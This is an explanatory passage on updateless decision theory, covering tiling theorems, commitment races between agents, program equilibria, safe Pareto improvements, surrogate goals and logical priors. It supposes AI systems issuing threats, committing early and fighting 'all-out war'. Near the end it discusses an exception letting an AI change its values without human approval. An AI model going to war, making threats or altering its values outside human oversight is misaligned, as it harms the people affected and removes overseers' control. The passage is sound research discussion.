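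Demski and colleagues don't find the theorem very satisfying. A single calculation fixes every act in advance, so no stage of the agent ever has to trust another. No powerful agent could work this way either. An agent that receives 20 bits of data before it acts might see any of about a million inputs. With two possible acts after each input, it would have to compare 2^1,048,576 policies, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

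### Choosing one act at a time

A UDT 1.0 agent considers only the input it has received and picks the response that is best according to its prior. This fits the Vingean principle better because the agent can remain unsure how it would respond to other inputs. But that uncertainty can give it a reason to edit itself.

As in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, such an agent can settle for the worse option because it expects to choose the same option on the other occasion. In a version from Demski and colleagues, the agent presses a red or green button, forgets which it pressed, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. If the agent is fairly sure that its second press will be red whatever it does now, it presses red. But if it could press green and also edit itself to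 press green the second time, it would be sure of $10, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The second theorem does so by assuming *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each act it prescribes, judged on its own, is at least as good as the act the agent would actually perform after the same observation. The button game violates this because pressing green both times is the best policy, but pressing green the first time looks worse than pressing red.

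**Theorem 2.** *Given policy fairness and policy coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act.*

Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying act to every ordinary one. By policy fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Policy coordination then implies that the act prescribed by the effective version is at least as good as the self-modifying one. But that act is an ordinary one, which contradicts the supposed preference.

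The proof is valid, but it assumes most of what it was supposed to explain. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself here only because they assumed it regards its own decisions as good. They wanted the agent to reach this view by thinking about how it makes decisions.

### Trust based on the decision rule

Their third theorem comes closer to this. It replaces the two assumptions with five others:

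- **Limited self-modification.** Each edit fixes one act after one other observation, and the act it fixes isn't itself an edit.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Making an edit is worth the same as pretending to make it if the agent's policy already contains the act that the edit would force.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Suppose the agent is to respond to two observations, and some pair of responses is best. If it knows only that its second response will be the one from the best pair, it must expect at least as much as it would from the best pair itself. (*Argmax* is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
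- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best second response, judged on its own, is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, although it may not know which acts the rule will select.

**Theorem 3.** *Given these five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act.*

Suppose the agent could edit itself now so that it will perform a certain act later. The proof compares the value of making that edit with the value of leaving its later self free to choose.

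1. By fine-grained fairness, the edit is worth the same as pretending to make it when the later act will be the forced one anyway.
2. This is one pair of acts without any editing, so it is worth no more than the best such pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best act now, given that the later act will be "whichever belongs to the best pair."
4. By action coordination, the later act can equally be "whichever is best on its own."
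5. The agent already knows that it will choose its later act in this way, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary act now.

So the edit is worth no more than the best ordinary act. The agent reaches this conclusion knowing only how it will decide, not what it will do later, as the Vingean principle requires.

Action coordination fails in the button game. The best pair of choices is green and green, but the agent isn't certain that its second self, judging on its own, will find green best.

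### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Demski and colleagues think faith in joint argmax is too strong. It requires the agent to either know how good its later act will be or overestimate it, though the agent needn't know which act its rule will select. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

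Suppose a chess program knows a move that would win 80 percent of the time. Later, it will have time to search, and would find a move that wins 90 percent of the time. If the program expects the search to find a move that wins only 70 percent of the time, it will prefer to edit itself now to play the move it knows. It would bind itself because it underestimates its later self, and it would lose more games as a result.

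The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to contradictions. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a consistent framework for such reasoning, but no real computer could carry out the calculations.

Demski and colleagues admit that limiting each edit to one later act is a severe restriction. They think a better theorem could relax it considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. An edit that permanently changes the agent, such as a permanent commitment, affects infinitely many later decisions, so the agent never sees all its consequences and can't learn from them whether such edits are wise.

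### Agents that haven't finished thinking

A more realistic theorem would apply to an agent that is uncertain about facts it could calculate, such as the trillionth digit of pi or the result of its own later search. Demski and colleagues call this *computational uncertainty*. The usual laws of probability don't allow for it, since they require an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows.

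One traditional defence of those laws is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that the person will accept and is bound to lose money on. But a bookmaker who can work out digits of pi that the agent can't will win money from it however sensible its beliefs are. *Logical induction*, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and others, therefore has a weaker requirement, which is roughly that the agent's beliefs must not be easy to exploit, given how much calculation the bookmaker would need.

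Logical induction alone doesn't give an updateless agent useful probabilities for the long lists of beliefs it might come to hold, which it needs in order to choose a policy. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed additional rules to fill the gap. One is that today's probability for a statement must equal the average of the probabilities the agent might give it tomorrow:

P_today(φ) = Σ over Q of P_today(tomorrow's beliefs are Q) × Q(φ).

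An agent obeys this rule if it gives φ a probability of 60 percent today and thinks its probability tomorrow is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent. But an agent that is wrongly certain its beliefs will never change also obeys it. That agent would see no point in deciding in advance what to do if it changed its mind, which is what a policy is for. Demski and colleagues therefore think Eisenstat's rules are incomplete.

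They suggest two more rules. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes something about every number should also believe it about any particular number, even in statements too long for it to have considered. They conjecture that some version of these rules would let them extend their results for UDT 1.0 to agents with limited computation. In earlier work, Demski and Martín Soto constructed an updateless agent based on logical induction, but it wasn't a very good one, and the work didn't produce a tiling theorem.

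### Learning to trust one's later choices

In notes published in October 2025, Abram Demski describes trying to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. His first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal one.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an unsigned manuscript written after September 2025, judging by its citations, and it shows no sign of peer review. It takes a different approach, letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so if the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent prefers an edit to its best ordinary act by at most ε. In the chess example, the program valued the known move at 80 percent and its later choice at 70 percent, so it could prefer the edit by at most 10 percentage points.

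The manuscript then argues that when an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results, its average error over all rounds shrinks towards zero. If the best option is better than every other by at least some fixed amount, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses badly also shrinks to zero.

This still requires that the agent's choice after one observation give it no evidence about its choice after another. The manuscript gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. The agent makes two choices, the first between acts A and B. If the second choice is good, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.8. If it is bad, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.1, so A is better by 0.1 either way. But suppose choosing A is a sure sign that the second choice will be bad, and choosing B that it will be good. The agent then expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, and chooses B. This is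 Newcomb's problem again, with the agent's second choice in place of the predictor's forecast.

The manuscript offers two ways to do without the independence assumption. The agent can check that the act it actually performs is best whatever its other choice is, but it may then settle for a policy that isn't the best available. Or it can commit to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It will then find the best combination, but only if it gets to play many times.

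Neither an average over many rounds nor a habit of experimenting fits most commitments. The coin game and the hitchhiker's rescue each happen only once. Even over many rounds, an agent could break its promise in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its average would look excellent, with only seven broken promises in the first million rounds, but it would never stop breaking them. A predictor that could identify those rounds would withhold its prize in them, and a driver who could do the same would leave the agent in the desert.

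## What happens when several agents each try to bind first?

In the coin game, only the agent could bind itself, and the predictor responded to what it foresaw. If two agents can both make lasting commitments, each wants the other to be the one that responds.

### A game of Chicken

Ann and another driver head towards each other on a narrow road. Any driver who can still steer will swerve at the last moment, so a driver can keep going straight only by binding herself beforehand, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The payoffs below list Ann's first.

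| | Bob binds himself | Bob can still steer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann binds herself | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Ann can still steer | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob sees that Ann has thrown out her wheel, he can swerve and get −1 or throw out his own wheel and get −10, so he swerves. Ann gets 1 by using the same tactic as Schelling's house buyer.

Now suppose each has to decide without knowing what the other has done. If Bob binds himself with probability p, binding is worth

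(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

to Ann, and keeping her wheel is worth −p. Binding blind therefore pays only if p is below 0.1.

At the symmetric equilibrium, each driver binds with probability 0.1 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. They crash in one game out of 100, and the crashes account for the whole loss, because a lone binder's gain equals the other driver's loss. If neither could bind, each would get 0. In each of the two other equilibria, one driver always binds and the other never does. These avoid the crash, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

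The drivers may also misjudge each other. If each thinks the other is 5 percent likely to bind, each expects 0.45 from binding and −0.05 from waiting, so both bind and get −10.

### What counts as first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how races to commit first arise among consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, although all would benefit from first learning more about the world and one another.

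For Kokotajlo, which agent is "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on the clock. If Ann throws out her steering wheel at noon and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his at five past, neither was first and they crash. But if Bob is a program that works out on Monday that Ann will bind herself on Friday, and it resolves to swerve, Ann has won the race four days before she does anything.

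An agent can therefore lose the race to commit by thinking first. Soto argues that even a rough guess at what the other side will do may change an agent's choice, which gives the other side power over the agent. As with the digit of pi, the agent has to decide in advance which guesses to ignore. Becoming updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making a great many commitments at once, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A real agent can't work out all the consequences of those commitments beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before it makes them.

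A reader suggested that Bob could wear a blindfold. Ann would then have no reason to throw out her wheel, since he couldn't see her do it. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is much like a commitment, because Bob has bound himself to act on his prior and Ann now has to adapt to him.

*The Commitment Races problem* also gives reasons why AI systems might handle commitment races worse than people do. An AI system can commit itself through its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may have less of a reputation to lose. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

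### When both sides want only what is fair

A race to bind first can end badly even if no agent is trying to exploit the others. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the standard. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

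These are two standard ways to divide a gain. Suppose two agents have two litres of water to share, but the second has only a one-litre jug. If the first gets x litres and the second gets y, then x can be at most 2, and y can be at most the smaller of 1 and 2 − x. If they don't agree, neither gets any.

- The Nash solution makes the product xy as large as possible. One litre each gives a product of 1, while 1.2 and 0.8 litres give only 0.96. The solution is (1, 1).
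- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have had. The first could have had 2 litres and the second 1, so x must be twice y. The solution is (4/3, 2/3).

The second agent can argue that it is asking for only half the water, and the first that each of them should get two thirds of what it could have had. But if the first has bound itself to accept no less than 4/3 litres and the second no less than 1, they need 7/3 litres and have only 2. If each had bound itself to the solution that favours the other, a third of a litre would have been left over.

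If both agents had large jugs, both solutions would give them a litre each, so an agent that tested its idea of fairness only on symmetrical cases would never discover that the two solutions can differ. It might also bind itself before hearing of the other solution.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Suppose he and another agent have $10 to divide, and he considers $5 each fair. The other agent demands $6 and has bound itself to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent then expects slightly less than the $5 it could have had by asking for a fair split, however early it made the commitment. Yudkowsky expects only about $3.33, but an agent that foresees his policy has no reason to demand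 $6.

Bob could do something similar in Chicken. If he swerves for a bound driver with probability 10/11, Ann's expected payoff from binding herself is 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0, no more than she would get if neither driver were bound. But if she has already bound herself, Bob's policy gives him about −1.82 on average, compared with −1 if he always swerves.

Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably manage something like this. He is less sure about the AI systems people will build. Their designers might give them one of the standard decision theories, or the systems might pick up crude ideas about bargaining early on and commit themselves before they learn better. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone knows the solution even in principle. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer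 for one game into a general decision theory.

Soto objects that the same reasoning supports the opposite policy. Yudkowsky punishes demands above $5 so that an opponent who adapts to him will ask for $5. But an opponent who thinks $6 is fair could punish anyone who thinks $5 is fair, so that Yudkowsky would do best to change his view of what is fair. Either policy works if the other side adapts, and each side has a reason not to adapt.

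DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts a compatible policy, or if opponents choose theirs in response to it. DiGiovanni adds that updateless choice guarantees neither condition. It can keep an agent from making a commitment that overlooks an obvious contingency, but two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

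Yudkowsky replied that no opponent can make him give way by being more sophisticated. Soto pointed out that Yudkowsky also loses money when he refuses to give way, and asked why most superintelligent systems should share his norm. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will settle the matter. A program that improves at Go becomes more likely to beat a person, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself.

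Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One of them always carries out his threats, and he makes the other work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. She can free herself by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening her would then be pointless. But one day he forgets that she has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores him and they both die. Her policy works only against someone who knows about it and takes it into account, so it also wouldn't help against someone who bound himself before he could learn of it.

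There are also reasons for optimism. In Chicken, committing without knowing whether the other driver has committed stops being worthwhile once a tenth of the other drivers do it, and Kokotajlo notes that threats become less attractive as more agents resist them. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. An AI system could also delay thinking about what hostile agents might do until it understood bargaining better. DiGiovanni expects capable agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, although he thinks the usual arguments for this are overstated.

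An agent that follows Yudkowsky's policy can make it unprofitable for others to commit early against it. But two agents can still race to commit first if each thinks the other will probably give in, even when every other agent follows a policy like his.

### Programs that read each other's code

An agent can also make its commitment depend on the other side's commitment. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) cites Moshe Tennenholtz's definition of a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

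In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A player can submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect." If both players submit it, they get 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to a 1984 paper. Even a CDT agent can use it, because each program's response to the other's code is an ordinary causal effect.

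The program is brittle, since it defects against one that differs from it by a single character. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses some more tolerant ones. The Löbian FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two of them might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an agent to approve its successor, helps here. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate:

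1. From the code, one can prove that A is equivalent to □B and B to □A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, and by step 1 both programs cooperate. So one can prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, one can therefore prove "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

Another program, the εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one cooperates outright. With ε at 0.05, the chain averages about 20 programs. With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts nearly two new simulations on average, so the number can grow without end.

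Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to cooperate safely, but the drivers in Chicken disagree about who should swerve. If one driver submits a program that always goes straight and the other submits one that always swerves, the two programs form a program equilibrium, and either driver can be the one who goes straight. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself, which in Chicken is −1. Letting programs read each other's code therefore makes more agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the players reach, and the players still have to choose their programs before they see each other's.

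The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, published an agenda on this problem in April 2026. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could guard against this by adding a clause that cancels the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But the Center points out that each may leave the clause out because it expects the other to exploit it by demanding more.

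### A delay before commitments bind

A proposal called Boomerang would build such a clause into the system that agents use to make commitments, which might be an international body or a blockchain such as Ethereum. The system records when each commitment arrives and makes it binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw. Only the agent whose commitment arrived later can make its decision depend on the other's.

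Suppose the delay is one minute. Ann registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob does the same without seeing hers. They have most of a minute to notice the clash. Bob submits "withdraw if Ann confirms", Ann confirms, and Bob swerves. Ann gets 1 and Bob gets −1, instead of −10 each. Another rule lets Ann make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. For example, if swerving would wreck his car's paintwork, he could pay her a little to stop instead.

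Registering first is still an advantage, so the agents race at the start, but a crash is much worse than losing that race. Bob can also confirm anyway and hope that Ann will lose her nerve. The biggest difficulty is that everyone has to use the system, and an agent that can rewrite its own code and prove to others that it has done so can bind itself at once instead. Agents may be more willing to accept the delay while none of them knows who will be fastest, as with other agreements made under shared uncertainty.

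### Safe Pareto improvements

When agents can't prevent incompatible demands, trying to make the resulting conflict less harmful can leave them worse off. Suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −2 instead of −10. Binding blind is now the better choice whenever the other driver binds with probability below 0.5. At the new symmetric equilibrium, they crash in a quarter of all games and each expects −0.5, compared with −0.1 before. If each still bound only one time in ten, each would expect −0.02.

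The aim is therefore to reduce the damage while everyone bargains as if nothing had changed. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with, so they can accept it without agreeing on what would otherwise have happened. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes that whether Alice and Bob would do better to play Chicken or receive $5 each depends on which equilibrium they would play. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

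Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on a version of Chicken with different payoffs and an extra option for the second player, which is to concede. If the second player concedes, the first gets 8 and the second gets 0, whatever the first does. The second player always does better by swerving, so it would normally never concede.

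The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They commit beforehand to what they will do after each result. For instance, if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with paper |
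|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the last column is half the original plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs like this doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so the players have the same reasons to write "dare" as to dare in the original game. If they play both games the same way, neither can end up worse off.

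This method can't improve the Chicken game at the start of this section. The drivers' payoffs add up to 0 unless they crash, and can never add up to more, so one driver can gain only if the other loses. Any rescaling that leaves 1, 0 and −1 unchanged also leaves −10 unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can get around this in almost any game whose total payoff isn't constant, if they can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to what they write.

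In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues describe programs that make their usual demands but can renegotiate if those demands would lead to conflict. If both programs are willing to renegotiate, each proposes less harmful outcomes, and they accept one that both have proposed. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, and the second would trigger a doomsday device if they failed to agree. After renegotiation, they still fight for control, but without the device.

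Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. In Chicken, the worst result would be −1 instead of −10. To avoid rewarding higher demands, an agent accepts only outcomes that are no better for the other side than if the agent had conceded.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is unsure how far these assumptions hold. The assumptions require that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They also restrict what an agent can believe about opponents that refuse to take part. Without assumptions like these, two agents might each insist on a different safe improvement, leaving their original problem unsolved.

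### Surrogate goals

An agent can also protect itself by changing what others will threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

In the small blackmail case, the blackmailer demands $100, and ignoring him costs the agent $500. If the agent gives in 60 percent of the time, its expected loss is 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $500 = $260. Now suppose the agent first edits itself to care about a worthless file, and to count losing the file as very slightly worse than losing $500. The blackmailer then does a little better by threatening the file. He still gets his $100 about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise he deletes the file. Judged by the agent's original goal, the expected loss falls to about $60.

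Agents could similarly protect themselves from war by agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war if negotiations fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

In both cases, an agent that expects less damage may be tempted to demand more. The other side will then refuse to take part, so the agent has to show that its demands haven't changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two definitions of unchanged demands. The agent's demands could be the same whether or not the other side takes part, or the same as if the agent had known from the start that the other side wouldn't. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the other side would refuse. Which condition other agents would insist on is still an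 open question.

### Which commitments should come first

A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other commitment about bargaining. In the blackmail case, an agent that knew it was about to adopt the new goal could first bind itself to refuse every demand, since it would lose only a file it doesn't yet care about. The blackmailer would then have no reason to threaten the file instead of the agent's money. If the agent adopts the goal first, it already cares about the file when it decides how to respond to threats, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't consider it proven that the goal must come first, but says the argument is stronger if agents have to satisfy the second of the two conditions on demands.

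Waiting too long to propose a safe improvement could rule it out, because agents may be harder to persuade once one of them has committed. But an early commitment can also rule out a safe improvement by accident. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

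According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without any special effort, but this is far from certain. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe improvements (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). The Center doesn't want to train models to avoid commitments in general, because they might then delay the commitments that make safe improvements possible.

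## What if an agent binds itself before it has thought of everything that matters?

In a commitment race, an agent gains by binding itself early, but the earlier it does so, the less it knows about what it should bind itself to. It may have false probabilities, such as thinking the predictor's coin is fair when it lands Heads 95 percent of the time. It may not yet have worked out some mathematical fact that affects the payoffs. Or it may never have thought of a relevant possibility, such as a second predictor that rewards people who would have refused to pay the first one.

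An agent can partly guard against false probabilities by writing exceptions into its policy, such as "pay after Heads, unless I learn that the coin is biased." Exceptions for mathematical facts are harder to evaluate, because the usual laws of probability assume an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. And an agent can't write a specific exception for a possibility it hasn't thought of.

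### A coin game on a digit of pi

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a problem from Wei Dai in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. An AI has to write a successor that will play the game. If the millionth digit of pi is even, the predictor will ask the successor for $100. If it is odd, the predictor will give the successor $10,000, provided the successor would have paid had the digit been even. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI receives the successor's winnings and bears its losses.

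The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay when asked. If it thinks odd and even are equally likely, a successor that pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a successor that refuses is worth nothing. So the AI writes one that pays.

If the millionth digit of pi is even, the successor will be able to prove this before it hands over the money. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different, so to the successor the request looks like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. But if the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi and wants its successors to honour those bets, it seems to need a *logical prior*, a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after it has proved some of the statements false. Ignoring one's own calculations in this way is called logical updatelessness.

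An agent that just uses its latest mathematical beliefs will lose money in such games. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take a payoff of either 5 or 10. The agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take the 5 if the bit were 0. When the bit is 0, the agent knows it can't get the reward, so it takes the 10. A predictor that foresees this will withhold the reward when the bit is 1.

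It is also unclear what the predictor in Dai's problem should calculate. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the successor would have done if the digit had been even. Running the successor won't help, because the successor will calculate the digit and find that it is odd. The predictor could tell the successor that the digit is even and stop it from checking, but then the successor would be responding to a claim rather than a proof.

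Readers of the post suggested comparing proofs. From the false assumption that the digit is even, one can prove both that the successor pays and that it refuses, so the predictor could go by whichever proof is shorter. One reader objected that if there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, an agent might be unable to arrange for an even shorter proof that it pays, and would lose the prize. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a method that scores each mathematical theory by the chance that the theory passes a randomly chosen consistency check, but the method has the same problem when it is used to work out what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

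### Why early mathematical beliefs make poor commitments

Even if someone solved these problems, the agent would still need a source for its logical prior. The probabilities it starts with may reflect little more than how few calculations it has done.

Suppose the predictor replaces the digit of pi with the product of two consecutive whole numbers. It asks for $100 if the product is even and offers $10,000 if it is odd. The product is always even, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A program that hasn't noticed this might assign equal probabilities to odd and even, and calculate that committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. If it permanently binds itself to that prior, it will lose $100 in every such game, even after it proves that the product is always even.

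A little more thought would have prevented this mistake. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. It learns to predict patterns in which statements are true, often long before it has the resources to check them. An agent using this algorithm might soon expect products of consecutive numbers to be even while remaining unsure about distant digits of pi. The agent could then think for a short, fixed time, choose the successor that looks best, and hand over to it.

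But somebody has to decide how long that time should be. If the agent thinks too little, it may make mistakes like the one about consecutive numbers. If it thinks for too long, it may calculate the digit it would have gained by betting on. The right length differs from fact to fact, and an agent that is choosing a policy for its whole life doesn't know which facts it will meet.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

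A reader of an essay by Martín Soto proposed avoiding logical priors. The agent would update on everything it calculates but remain updateless about what it observes. It would still pay in the ordinary coin game and in Parfit's hitchhiker, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the version of the coin game that uses a digit of pi, but the reader expected such games to be rare. An agent that saw one coming could bind itself beforehand, such as by building another agent.

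Soto replied that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation. An agent that reads the answer to a sum on a calculator's display learns a mathematical fact by looking at something. An agent can also learn a fact about the world by calculating. In an example from the discussion of Dai's problem, a safe contains a fact about the world, and the agent can work out the combination by solving a mathematical problem, so its ignorance of what is in the safe feels just like ignorance of the mathematics. The reader thought one could still count whatever reaches the agent from outside as observation and whatever it works out internally as calculation.

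Soto is more worried about what other agents would do. Suppose Ann, one of the drivers in the game of Chicken, can find out whether Bob will go straight either by watching him or by running a copy of his program. Under the proposal, she sticks to her policy if she watches him but adapts to him if she runs the program. Bob therefore gains by writing a program that always goes straight and making sure she can run it. Soto accepts that nobody is likely to offer an agent $10,000 over a digit of pi, but he thinks bargaining between agents that can reason about each other may often have the same structure. He would be happy to follow the proposal if he could rely on every other agent not to exploit this, but he doubts he can, since they may start from very different priors and commit themselves early.

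He also pointed out that an agent has to choose any extra commitment before it has thought much, so the commitment may be a bad one. The reader accepted that his agent would lose some value this way, but preferred that to the confusion that follows from ignoring one's own calculations. The reader's position seems reasonable if such losses are small, but their size depends on how many other agents set out to exploit those that adapt to their own calculations.

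### A driver Ann never thought of

An agent may think for a long time and still overlook a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses what a bound agent should do when such a possibility occurs to it, an event known as *awareness growth*.

Its example is a game of Chicken against a predictor, which foresees Ann's policy and moves first. Ann sees its move before making her own. The payoffs are those of the earlier game, where each driver loses 10 in a crash. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, the predictor will swerve and she will get 1. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, it will go straight and she will get −1.

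Some predictors, however, may go straight whatever Ann's policy is. The post calls these crazy, although they needn't be irrational. A driver of this type might want to crash, might have misjudged Ann, or might have bound itself earlier on the basis of an idea of fairness she has never considered. Let p be the probability that the predictor is crazy. Going straight whatever happens is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p.

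An agent that swerves whenever the predictor goes straight gets −1, because both types then go straight. So going straight is the better policy only if p is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Ann that a predictor might be crazy. Going straight seems certain to get her 1, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees the predictor going straight. An ordinary predictor would have swerved, and she realizes that some drivers never do. She decides that she should have given this possibility a 30 percent chance from the start. With that probability, her policy was worth 1 − 3.3 = −2.3, and she should have chosen to swerve.

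If she has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, it is too late to swerve. But a software agent can choose in advance how a discovery like this will affect its commitments.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan even after becoming aware of possibilities it hadn't considered. Closed-minded Ann goes straight and crashes. Her plan may also stop making sense, for example if she discovers that an act it prescribes is impossible. She could then choose the possible act closest to the prescribed one, or reconsider her plan only in such cases.

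Every time its awareness grows, an *ex-ante-optimal open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior that fits what it has already done. If Ann is this kind of agent and her prior for crazy predictors is 30 percent, she swerves.

Ann's choice depends on the probability she decides she should have given crazy predictors, not just on what she sees. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would swerve for any predictor that went straight, however rare crazy ones were, because −1 is better than −10. If open-minded Ann decides that the probability should have been only 5 percent, her original policy is worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. She then keeps going straight, even though she is about to crash, because that policy makes ordinary predictors swerve.

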